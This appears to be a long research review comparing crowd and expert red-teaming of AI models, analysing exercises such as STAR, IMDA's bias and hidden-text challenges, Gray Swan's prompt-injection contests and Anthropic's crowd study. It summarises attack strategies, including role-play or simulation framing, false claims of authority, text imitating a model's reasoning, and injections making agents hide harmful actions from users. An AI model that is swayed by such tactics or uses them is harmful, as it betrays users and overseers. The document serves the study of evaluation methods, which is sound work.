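- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, by race, gender or both

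In the meal-planner example, a tester might have to use moderate pressure to seek dangerous dietary advice while pretending to research a recipe, but she would still have to invent the conversation.

Random assignment makes the results easier to analyse, because when testers choose their own targets, a high number of stereotypes about one group may only show that more testers targeted it. Weidinger and colleagues spread the attacks fairly evenly across groups, apart from a few for which they couldn't recruit enough people. They found that the combination of race and gender predicted failures better than adding their separate effects. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a difference that a simple total of stereotypes would not have shown.

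To test coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with those from DEF CON, from Anthropic's 2022 crowd study and from real users who had flagged a chatbot's reply. They used a program to sort up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 groups by meaning. The shares below come from their counts, with some related groups combined:

| Theme | STAR | DEF CON | Anthropic | Flagged by users |
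| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race and gender bias | 42% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Crime and malicious requests | 4% | 8% | 36% | 2% |
| Passwords and personal or financial data | under 1% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Three largest of the 20 groups together | 56% | 43% | 52% | 55% |

The instructions clearly steered people, since STAR asked for stereotypes and hate speech and got many conversations about them. Weidinger and colleagues also conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. The evidence for this is weaker because, by the crude measure in the last row, STAR's conversations were the most concentrated of the four sets and DEF CON's the least.

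DEF CON is also a poor example of an open-ended exercise. Weidinger and colleagues point out that its conversations clustered around narrow topics such as private data, but the organisers had set a challenge to extract a hidden card number, so the private-data cluster may be another case of people doing what the organisers asked. The exercises also used different models, whose writing styles could affect how the program grouped the conversations, and nobody randomly assigned testers to one kind of instruction or the other.

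Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the conversations users flagged (last column), but no more than about 1 percent in any of the three red-team exercises. The comparison isn't quite fair, because users could flag a reply for being useless as well as harmful, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files as many users can. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a well-organised crowd can miss much of what goes wrong in ordinary use. The comparison also covers only the subjects people tried. Measuring coverage fully would require estimating how many faults each exercise found and missed.

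### Matched judges

STAR's stronger contribution is its evidence on judging. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and added another rating, and the researchers kept all three. Doctors and other medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group judged hate speech and stereotypes.

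To test whether this matching mattered, the researchers also gave some of the hate speech and stereotype conversations to people outside the targeted group. Group members said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases, while outsiders said so in 39 percent. (The paper's main text gives 30 percent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39.) For hate speech alone, the figures were 50 and 41 percent. For stereotypes, they were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

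Judges from the group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had said. Outsiders were also more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer when they cleared the chatbot.

Weidinger and colleagues treat the members' verdicts as more authoritative because they are the people the speech would harm. That's reasonable, but it rests on a view about whose judgement should count. The experiment shows that matched judges are more sensitive to hate speech, but it can't show that they are more accurate because there was no independent answer to check them against.

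Matching attackers to the targeted group made no clear difference. Testers from that group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of conversations, and other testers did so in 29 percent. An organiser who can afford to recruit only a few people with experience of a harm should therefore probably employ them as judges first, at least when the harm has already been named. They might be more useful as attackers if they could choose which harms to look for, which STAR's instructions mostly didn't allow.

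Even with careful matching, agreement among judges was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the four-point scale, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Judges often disagreed about what the rule meant, such as whether a story about discrimination promoted it or only described it. Some blamed the tester for tricking a chatbot that had at first behaved well.

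The third judge helps in these cases by weighing the two arguments, and Weidinger and colleagues were impressed by how thoughtfully people did this. But they don't report how often a different third judge would have reached the same verdict, so arbitration may settle disputes without making the outcome much more repeatable. Judging also took participants slightly more time than attacking did (1,622 hours compared with 1,614).

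### The NIST pilot and its top scorers

The organizers of the 2024 exercise with NIST put much less effort into selecting participants. Kennedy and colleagues say they kept the entry rules as loose as possible and invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers and security professionals. Besides the meal planner, participants attacked a travel adviser and a film and television guide. They had to lead the travel adviser into factual errors or nonsensical plans, and get the film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

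The three scenarios would have been a good test of how much clear criteria matter. A judge can usually decide whether a reply gives away an ending, and a factual error in a travel plan is also easy to check. "Nonsensical" leaves more room for argument, since one judge might call a two-hour stop in Rome absurd and another might call it rushed. Kennedy and colleagues don't report how many violations people found in each scenario or how often judges agreed, so readers can't tell from their paper how much clear criteria mattered.

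The organizers chose testers for their next event, held at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, from the pilot's 30 highest scorers, so the group was closer to an expert team. The testers worked in two teams and attacked office software from four suppliers, looking for failures in six risk categories. They also had to assess whether these categories, which came from NIST's guidance, were useful for red-teaming.

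The interviews with testers in China suggested that job titles can be a poor guide to skill, which makes selecting people by their results appealing. But a high score in one contest also reflects free time, luck and how well someone's approach suited the three scenarios. Some of the 30 would probably have scored lower in a second round. The organisers could have tested how well the selection identified skill by giving the same office software to 30 other participants picked at random. They changed the software, the setting and the categories along with the people, so the effect of selection would be hard to isolate even with a full set of results.

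### Cultural bias in nine countries

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran the most useful test of contested judgement. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds, both of which tested four models for bias in English and regional languages. In November, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came to Singapore from nine Asian countries. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online.

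To define the harm before the event, the specialists held workshops, collected examples and voted on which biases mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants chose caste, for instance, and South Koreans chose physical appearance. The organisers then settled on four common categories and a fifth for concerns specific to one country. They told testers to behave like ordinary users, gave them examples of suitable prompts and trained the judges on borderline cases.

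Testers flagged replies that they considered biased, and a judge accepted or rejected each flag. Judges accepted 1,335 of the specialists' 2,209 flags (60.4 percent) and 1,887 of the online participants' 3,104 (60.8 percent). These similar rates appear to be good evidence that an online crowd can be as dependable as invited experts.

It is only one measure, though, and the rounds differed in other ways. The specialists worked for half a day and averaged about 41 flags each, while the online participants had 12 days and averaged about 10. The mix of countries and languages also changed. The specialists were experts in culture, and the organisers hardly expected them to know how to test an AI system. The result suggests that the online participants recognised bias about as well as the specialists, by the judges' standards. It doesn't show how either group would have compared with professional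 attackers.

The judges' standards are the bigger problem. IMDA breaks down the specialists' results by language and category:

| Kind of bias | Flags accepted in English | Flags accepted in regional languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Wealth and social class | 46.2% | 66.2% |
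| Particular to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% |

In English, the judges accepted 408 flags, rejected 408 and left 13 in dispute. Trained judges therefore agreed only about half the time when a specialist in a country's culture reported a biased reply. Some rejected flags may have been guesses, because accepted flags earned points and the scoring rules list no penalty for rejected ones. But the disagreement persisted despite workshops, definitions and training that organisers of other events often skip. Participants could use the named kinds of bias to decide where to look, but they and the judges still often disagreed about which replies were biased.

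IMDA takes the higher acceptance rate in regional languages as a sign that the models' safeguards may work less well outside English, but warns that other factors may have contributed. IMDA may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence for this. As at DEF CON, they leave out the attempts that testers didn't flag. IMDA-affiliated staff also judged the English replies, while each country had its own judge for the regional-language ones. A local judge may see a bias that an outsider misses, or may just be more lenient. The order of the categories nearly reverses between the two columns, so a ranking of the models' worst biases would depend on whether it used the English or the regional-language results.

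IMDA reports that acceptance rates varied significantly between countries and languages, which it cites as an example of how subjective the judging was. Judges struggled to give a yes-or-no verdict on borderline replies, and some would have preferred a sliding scale. IMDA also says more judges for the regional languages would have helped. Without separate verdicts on the same replies, nobody can calculate agreement statistics such as kappa or alpha. The small number of disputed flags isn't reassuring, because disputes rarely come to light when one person does the marking.

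A violation can be hard to define even for people who know the culture. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as lacking regional inclusivity. IMDA thought penalising the model might be wrong, because many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

Other cases raise doubts about validity. Some prompts forced the model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA's early observations suggest that the model might just have picked whichever group came first. Repeating the prompt with the groups in the opposite order would be an easy way to check. If the model then picks the other group, the original reply is still unpleasant, but it's poor evidence of a stereotype about the group it named.

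The scoring rules also shaped one of the headline results. IMDA reports that 86.1 percent of the specialists' accepted flags needed only one prompt, and concludes that bias is easy to elicit. But testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points with two prompts, one point with three, and none after that. The organisers wanted short exchanges because these are easier to turn into a benchmark. The figure shows that single prompts often worked, but it can't show how bias develops over longer conversations, which the rules discouraged.

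### Replacing the judge with hidden text

IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, avoided disputes about bias by testing for leaks of secret data instead. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated apps, each containing hidden text that testers tried to extract in English and again in a regional language. The hidden text was different for each tester, which made copying answers harder. Partner institutes in 14 countries nominated the testers, who included AI researchers, security specialists and linguists, so this was closer to expert testing than to an open call.

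The results are easier to interpret than those from 2024 because a computer could check each answer and IMDA calculated success rates from the total number of attempts. Attacks that exploit how a system breaks text into small units succeeded 22 percent of the time in English and 53 percent in regional languages. Attacks that relied on social norms or authority succeeded more often in English, at 38 percent, than in regional languages, at 26 percent. This is better evidence that safeguards vary between languages than the 2024 acceptance rates were, and it suggests that English isn't always safer.

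Even without a human judge, not every finding was repeatable, since the same prompt could succeed on one run and fail on the next. Removing the judge also narrowed what the exercise could measure, because an app that protects a hidden phrase might still insult its users. The apps were simulations on two fairly small open models, so the percentages may not apply to commercial products with stronger defences.

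The testers' skill varied considerably even after nomination and training. Everyone solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six people solved all seven in both. With a rule this clear, an organiser who only wants to know whether an app can leak needs just one of those six. The 2024 organisers couldn't pick out the best testers this way, because they would have had to know whose idea of bias was right.

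### Does the wording of the instructions matter?

These exercises gave their testers very different instructions, which may have affected how many violations they found. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that instructions varied in 13 ways, such as length, use of examples and how precisely they named the harm. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm could give their testers instructions with almost nothing in common.

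In their experiment, an AI model carried out the attacks, using 45 rewritten versions of real instructions. These covered three kinds of harm at three levels of precision. The broadest level named a general harm, such as physical harm. The middle level named a type within it, such as loss of life, and the most specific also named one way of causing it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, out of roughly 20,800 with usable replies.

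| Harm | Broad instruction | Middle | Most specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded most often with the broadest instructions and least often with the middle ones. The rise in success from the middle to the most specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as instructions became more precise. The drop was sharpest for physical harm on the best-defended model, from 13.9 percent with broad instructions to about 5 percent with either of the more precise versions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, while a vague request can avoid them.

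Instructions that defined the harm also led to fewer successes. Success varied with instruction length much as it did with precision. Testers succeeded 18.0 percent of the time with short instructions, 14.9 percent with medium-length ones, and 19.2 percent with long ones.

These differences are statistically significant but fairly small. The four features tested explain only about 6 percent of the variation in whether an attack worked. The significance may also be somewhat overstated, because each version of the instructions produced 500 attacks that probably resembled each other, and the statistical model has no term for the individual version. However, the main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a much stronger model as the attacker and when they used one as the target, so a quirk of one small model is unlikely to explain them.

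These results apply only indirectly to human crowds. An AI attacker has its own safety training, so a precise definition of a harm might make it more cautious but wouldn't have that effect on a paid tester. People also get bored, copy each other and chase points, which a model may not do. The results are a good reason to publish the instructions along with any success rate, but I wouldn't use them to decide how much detail to give a crowd.

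STAR shows that people will follow detailed instructions, but it had no comparison group attacking the same chatbot with vaguer ones. An organiser could test the difference quite cheaply by randomly giving half of a crowd a bare harm category and the other half a full definition. Judges would then mark both sets of conversations without knowing which instructions each tester had received. This would show whether full definitions reduce the number of successful attacks, and whether judges agree more about the attacks that do succeed.

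## Crowd tests in which attacks must be invented

Even when an organiser names the harm, the testers usually have to work out how to cause it. Familiar tricks often fail on a well-defended model, so they have to think of new ones. A crowd has the advantage of making far more attempts than specialists can, though specialists seem the natural choice for this work.

### How a weak crowd can beat a strong expert

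Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and no attempt affects any other. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Say an expert has a 5 percent chance of breaking the meal planner on each attempt, and a member of the public has a 0.1 percent chance. Ten attempts by the expert will produce at least one success about 40 percent of the time. Three thousand attempts by the public will do so about 95 percent of the time. The expert is fifty times as good per attempt, but the public tries three hundred times as often. (The expert would also reach 95 percent with 59 attempts, so a lot depends on how long she is willing to work.)

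Research on contests supports the idea that adding participants helps most when nobody knows what will work. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, analyzed 9,661 software contests and found that adding competitors made everyone try less hard but raised the chance that somebody would produce an exceptional solution. The higher chance of an exceptional solution outweighed the lost effort for uncertain problems, but not for fairly predictable ones.

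Inventing an attack on a well-defended model looks like an uncertain problem, so this evidence suggests the opposite of the claim attributed to Benkler. However, the evidence comes from software contests and concerns the best entry, whereas an organiser who wants to find many different faults also cares about the range of entries.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in a crowd they usually aren't. Suppose the 3,000 attempts contain only 100 different ideas, each tried by 30 people. If repeating an idea adds nothing, the chance of a success falls from 95 percent to about 10 percent. Repetition helps somewhat when a model's replies vary from run to run, so the true figure would be between the two.

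The formula also holds only if every tester has some chance of succeeding. Suppose the meal planner recommends a food that is dangerous for people who take a particular medicine. A tester who has never heard of the interaction has no reason to ask about it and wouldn't recognise the mistake if she saw it, so her p is effectively zero however many times she tries. The crowd is therefore likely to find the mistake only if someone in it knows about the interaction. If one person in 500 does, a crowd of 100 has about an 18 percent chance of including such a person, and a crowd of 1,000 has about an 86 percent chance. Hiring one pharmacist would be simpler if the organiser knew that a pharmacist was needed.

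The formula can be far off. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a recent contest in which entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, 0.5 percent of which succeeded. If entrants had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had had the same chance of success, they should have broken about 30 of the scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios were presumably much harder than others, and entrants may have kept returning to those where they already had a working attack.

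People in groups can also hinder each other. In *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?* (1958), Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four who worked alone and pooled their ideas afterwards. The people who worked alone came up with more ideas, even after the researchers removed duplicates. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Diehl and Stroebe traced much of the loss to turn-taking. While one person talks, the others have to wait, and they may forget their ideas.

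Entrants in an online contest all work at the same time in separate windows, so they don't have to take turns and are more like the people who worked alone. They may still read the same forums and chat channels, so copying remains a problem.

### Four exercises that left room for invention

Four large exercises left the method of attack to the testers and published enough detail to examine.

| Exercise | People | Attempts | Who judged success | Reward |
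| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowd study, published 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | The testers themselves, with reviewers for a sample of 1,000 | Mostly a fixed fee per five conversations |
| Adversarial Nibbler, first round, 2023 | 214, of whom 88 submitted something | More than 10,000 pairs of prompt and image | Five trained raters per submission | Leaderboard and a chance to publish |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | An AI judge, with appeals to human experts | $171,800 in prizes |
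| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | A program, an AI judge or both | $40,000 in prizes |

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic study. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models were far weaker than current ones. Anthropic gave the workers very loose instructions and asked them to write a short plan before each conversation. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of catching a bad reply. Afterwards workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35 percent of the time.

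Adversarial Nibbler was a public contest to find faults in image generators. Participants had to write a prompt that looked innocent but led a model to produce a sexual, violent, hateful or stereotyped picture. For each prompt, they saw up to 12 images from several models, without the models' names, then picked out a harmful image and described the method they had used (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler*). The task required invention because a prompt that openly asked for a violent picture wouldn't count.

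The spring 2025 contest covered many kinds of attack on AI agents. The late 2025 contest covered only indirect prompt injection, and entrants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Entrants could see the whole conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and could test an attack as often as they liked before submitting it. Dziemian and colleagues had asked companies to switch off additional filters, so the results apply to the models and not the finished products.

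### Who does the inventing

A few people did most of the work in the two exercises with published figures on how it was divided. In Anthropic's study, about 50 of the 324 workers made about 80 percent of the attempts, an average of roughly 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how the successes were divided among the workers, but they estimated each worker's skill with a statistical model and found that some were much more effective than others.

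The late 2025 contest was slightly more concentrated. Of its 464 entrants, the 50 who made the most attempts accounted for about 88 percent of all attempts, and the 50 with the most successes accounted for about 88 percent of all successes. If these were the same 50 people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and stood out more for persistence than for skill. But the two groups may differ, and Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

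The most reusable attacks came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes, and found five. The most successful template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person wrote all 63 attacks that used it. Three other people each wrote all the attacks for one of the next three templates, and nine people contributed to the fifth. Fewer than 1 percent of the entrants therefore produced four of the five templates.

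This concentration makes the published success rates less certain than they appear. For example, Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82 percent of attempts against tool-using agents succeeded, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96 percent. If a few dozen people made most of these attempts, clustering almost certainly makes the interval too narrow.

The organisers could not have invited only the four template writers, because they had no way of knowing who those people would be. An open contest may be useful mainly for finding such people. If so, admitting the other 460 entrants was part of finding those four, though some of the 460 may have found narrower attacks that a search for reusable templates would miss.

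### How many kinds of attack appeared

Counting different attacks is harder than counting attempts, because researchers have to decide how much two attacks must differ to count as separate. The simplest approach is to remove exact copies. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), which reuses the Adversarial Nibbler data, reports that four rounds of the contest produced 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 were unique. Copying may explain only some of the repeats, because each prompt produced several images and a participant could have submitted the same prompt more than once with different images.

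Different prompts can also use the same idea. One method in Adversarial Nibbler was to describe a harmless substance that would look like blood in a picture, and participants tried at least ten such substances. A computer would count these as separate prompts, but anyone who had seen two or three could probably have written the rest.

Dziemian and colleagues tried to count the underlying ideas. An AI model labeled each submission with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 labels. A program sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups, another AI model reduced the groups to a short list, and the researchers edited that list by hand into a final 27 strategies. These strategies included false claims of authority, invented emergencies, and instructions in a language the filters might not expect.

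The list has 27 entries largely because of how coarse the researchers wanted it to be, and they could have stopped at 1,000. It is still informative because most of the entries are familiar. Dziemian and colleagues describe two of the three most successful strategies as classic forms of social engineering (manipulating people or systems by persuasion) that earlier researchers had discussed at length.

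Which strategy entrants used also made little difference. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0 and 4.3 percent, whereas the rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. This comparison probably understates how much strategy matters, because the average attempt combined four strategies and each one's rate partly reflects the others. But it suggests that much of the entrants' skill lay in adapting known ideas to a particular scenario.

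The most reusable template fits this description. It used the old idea of presenting the situation to the agent as a simulation. Entrants used games, simulations or fiction in more than 9,000 attempts, yet one person found a version that worked across half the scenarios. The contest shows a fair amount of invention if that means finding a version that works where thousands of similar attempts have failed, but little if it means devising a new strategy.

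### What the crowd missed

Only the Anthropic study compares what a crowd found with what others found in the same models, and it does so informally. Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues report that the crowd's data contains no attacks of this type. In 38,961 attempts, no one in the crowd tried to get the models to write harmful computer code either, although the models' training data included code.

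More than 300 people missed role-play in nearly 39,000 attempts, even though it is a simple idea that needs no technical training. This is some of the best evidence that crowds are poor at inventing attacks. By late 2025, role-play was among the standard strategies.

Other explanations are plausible too. The staff had helped build the models, and their attack exploited the models' training to be helpful, which the workers may not have known about. Ganguli and colleagues also don't say how many hours the staff spent, or whether the crowd found anything that the staff had missed. No attacks involved code. The researchers suggest that more specialists might have thought of such attacks, and that they could have mentioned code in the instructions but kept these vague to encourage creativity.

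The crowd did surprise the researchers with some of its finds, including subtle ways to draw out misinformation and a small group of attacks about cruelty to animals. The workers may have been better at thinking of subjects than methods, which would make sense because they were recruited from the general public and knew about many parts of life but had little practice manipulating a language model.

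*Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), the proposal for the contest of the same name, argued that opening it to the public would bring in more perspectives and so reveal a wider range of problems. But the submissions over four rounds contained eight times as many sexual images as hateful ones. The models may have produced sexual images more readily, or participants may have found them easier to think of. The participants were also less varied than the word "public" suggests. The organisers advertised mainly to academics and held events at universities, and they estimate from website traffic that more than half the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

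### Whether new attacks kept arriving

In a contest in late 2025, an attempt near the end was about as likely to succeed as one near the beginning. Dziemian and colleagues plotted the number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts, and the lines stayed roughly straight. If the crowd had been running out of ideas, successes should have become rarer as the contest went on.

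A straight line doesn't show that people kept having new ideas, because an entrant who applies one good template to scenario after scenario also produces steady successes. Parts of the plot fit this explanation. Successes against two models rose sharply when entrants discovered templates that worked widely. Several other models became easier to break after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants were reusing an effective strategy they had found. The organisers removed only exact copies for the same scenario and model, so a copy with one word changed still counted as a new attack.

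The organisers of the spring 2025 contest added OpenAI's o3 late in the month, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have raised the measured success rate of attacks on it. Entrants had already had weeks to develop attacks on other models and could try the best of them on o3 immediately.

Strategies also persisted from one contest to the next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists text that imitates a model's own reasoning among the common strategies of spring 2025. Developers had about half a year to fix this known weakness, but in late 2025 the strategy had the highest success rate of all 27. An entrant has little reason to invent an attack when known ones still work.

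To measure whether new ideas were arriving, an organiser would need to record when each strategy or template first appeared. Gray Swan is in a good position to do this because, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it repeated the prompt injection contest five times between early 2026 and August. If later editions mostly contained the same 27 strategies, that would be fairly good evidence that the crowd had run short of new ones, at least for this type of scenario. The evidence would be weaker if the old strategies still worked, because entrants might have had new ideas but not needed them.

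### What pay and prizes encourage

Anthropic's study, which offered no prizes, is the clearest case of payment narrowing a search. Anthropic asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rely on their creativity, but paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, whatever they found. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused a template asking for an insult, filling in its two blanks differently each time. This was a sensible response to the payment scheme, because it let them complete more conversations per hour.

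Asking for creativity may still have helped a little. Feffer and colleagues review psychological research on such requests, which began with a 1957 study that found people gave more creative answers when told to be creative. Later studies found that the effect varied with the task and the rest of the instructions. None of the research they review on this point tested people attacking an AI system.

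In the spring 2025 contest, prizes for the total number of successes gave entrants a reason to reuse a good template as widely as possible, while prizes for being first to break a model gave them a reason to work on targets that nobody had beaten. The organisers also added new scenarios every week, which stopped entrants from spending the whole month on the same problems. They intended the leaderboards to encourage different strategies, but no prize specifically rewarded using a method that nobody else had used.

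A prize for every success can also draw people to easy targets, even though an organiser could learn more from one success against a hard target than from several against easy ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on each of the others between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus.

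The organisers of that contest hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each person. Most models attracted 130 to 160 people, so entrants didn't simply concentrate on the weakest ones. But the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received about 19,600 attempts to Opus's 12,000, so entrants may have spent longer where they were succeeding.

No organiser has tested these incentives by randomly offering some entrants a prize for total successes and others a prize for new methods. The experiment would be useful, but someone would have to judge which methods were new, and entrants with money at stake would probably dispute those judgements.

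### Invention under clear and unclear rules

The Gray Swan contests count against the claim that crowds become unreliable when they have to invent attacks. In spring 2025, entrants made all 22 models fail at every type of behaviour the organisers had targeted. In late 2025, entrants broke all 13 models, and beat two of them in every scenario those models faced. In the grid of inventiveness and measurability, these contests belong mostly where the search is inventive and the rule for success is clear.

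The contests are weaker evidence against Benkler's claim than they seem from the totals, because many entrants may not have been beginners. A caption in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the entrants "expert red-teamers", although anyone could enter. The contests show that an open call can produce working attacks, but not that untrained people can invent them.

The rules were also less clear in some scenarios than in others. In the late 2025 contest, a program could check whether an agent had taken the harmful action, but an AI judge usually had to decide whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. The judge scored the reply from 0 to 10, and all its scores had to pass a threshold of 7. The organisers had chosen that threshold from experience and had not tested it on these data. Only 7 of the 41 scenarios relied entirely on the program.

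Adversarial Nibbler is closer to the middle of the grid. An entry needed both a harmful image and a prompt that looked safe. To check the raters, Quaye and colleagues mixed in examples they had already labeled. The raters matched these labels 92 percent of the time when judging whether an image was harmful, but 82 percent when judging whether a prompt looked safe. The requirement that the prompt look safe made the task inventive, and it was also the harder one to judge.

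Anthropic's study had the least clear rule, because Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. It rose to 0.55 when they left out the attacker's rating, which suggests that attackers judged their work somewhat differently from the reviewers. Some attacks needed specialist knowledge to evaluate, and the researchers weren't sure whether the workers who made them had it.

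This seems to support the revised prediction that crowds struggle most when judges can't agree, though inventiveness probably didn't cause the disagreement. In Google's STAR exercise, which gave testers a specific rule and matched its judges to the subject, agreement on a yes-or-no verdict was 0.47. The two studies used different statistics and models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people can disagree about offensive replies just as much when the attacker has followed detailed instructions.

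The Korean exercise on stereotypes about regional universities adds little here because it required little invention. Feffer and colleagues also list it as having fewer than 100 participants, who worked for less than an hour.

None of these exercises varied how inventive the testers had to be while keeping the rule the same, so the effect of inventiveness alone remains unmeasured. An organiser could ask half of a crowd to use attacks from a library of known methods and the other half to beat the same model without them, with the same judges for both groups. If the second group had fewer successes but judges accepted the same share of its reports, the need to invent attacks would be reducing the crowd's output but not its reliability.

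Finding a harm that nobody has named is the hardest kind of invention. Anthropic's open-ended study has an advantage here over the prize contests, which accept only the harms their organisers have listed. The study's reviewers could label each conversation with up to two of 20 tags, and they often chose "Other". Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of harms is unlikely to be complete.

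## How expert testing performs, and direct comparisons

Organisers who doubt a crowd's findings usually turn to experts. But experts also overlook faults, disagree with each other and report violations that other people reject, so their work needs measuring in the same way. Experts often test under much better conditions than the public does, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from skill.

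### Knowledge, access and permission

Ren and colleagues note that red-teaming by hand takes knowledge both of a field and of how to provoke unexpected behaviour in a model. Few people have both, so organisers sometimes combine them in a team. For example, when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, its team had expertise in both biosecurity and attacking AI systems.

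The team also had far more access than a customer has. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The team could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests so the team could examine the others separately.

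A customer who gets a refusal from the meal planner can't tell what caused it. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning might see that a filter caught the word "peanut" after the model had failed to account for the allergy. The tester would then have found in one attempt a fault that the customer could miss after hundreds.

Permission matters most for dangerous subjects. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

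Specialists can also judge whether a dangerous answer would work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Graders gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A lay judge could probably see that the model had helped produce a plan, but not that the plan was unlikely to succeed.

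That exercise measured how much the model helps people rather than looked for faults, and several of its results are expert opinions. Each of the two problems had 16 participants, of whom 13 on one problem and 14 on the other thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. These estimates may be good, but checking them would require similar teams to attempt the task without the model.

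### A fault that only deep access revealed

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model. One had the full production safeguards, another had its outer biological filters switched off, and a third had neither the filters nor the model's training to refuse.

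SecureBio gave these versions a fixed set of requests that the model should have refused. The versions with full safeguards refused them, but an early version with the outer filters off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

A crowd attacking the finished product with the same requests would have seen only refusals. The fault still mattered, because the model's own refusals are the next safeguard if a filter fails. Once the filters were off, finding the fault took little skill at attacking, since a prepared list of questions was enough, though writing the list took biological knowledge. The discovery seems to have depended mostly on access, and a competent volunteer with the same list and access would probably have made it too.

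Some invented figures for the meal planner show how easily access can pass for skill. They give the number of faults each group finds in 100 hours:

| | A customer's access | Deep access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd | 4 | 10 |
| Experts | 6 | 15 |

With equal access, the experts find one and a half times as many faults as the crowd. Deep access multiplies either group's total by two and a half. But organisers usually give the crowd only the access a customer has and give the experts deep access. They then publish totals of 4 faults for the crowd and 15 for the experts, and readers will conclude that experts are almost four times as good.

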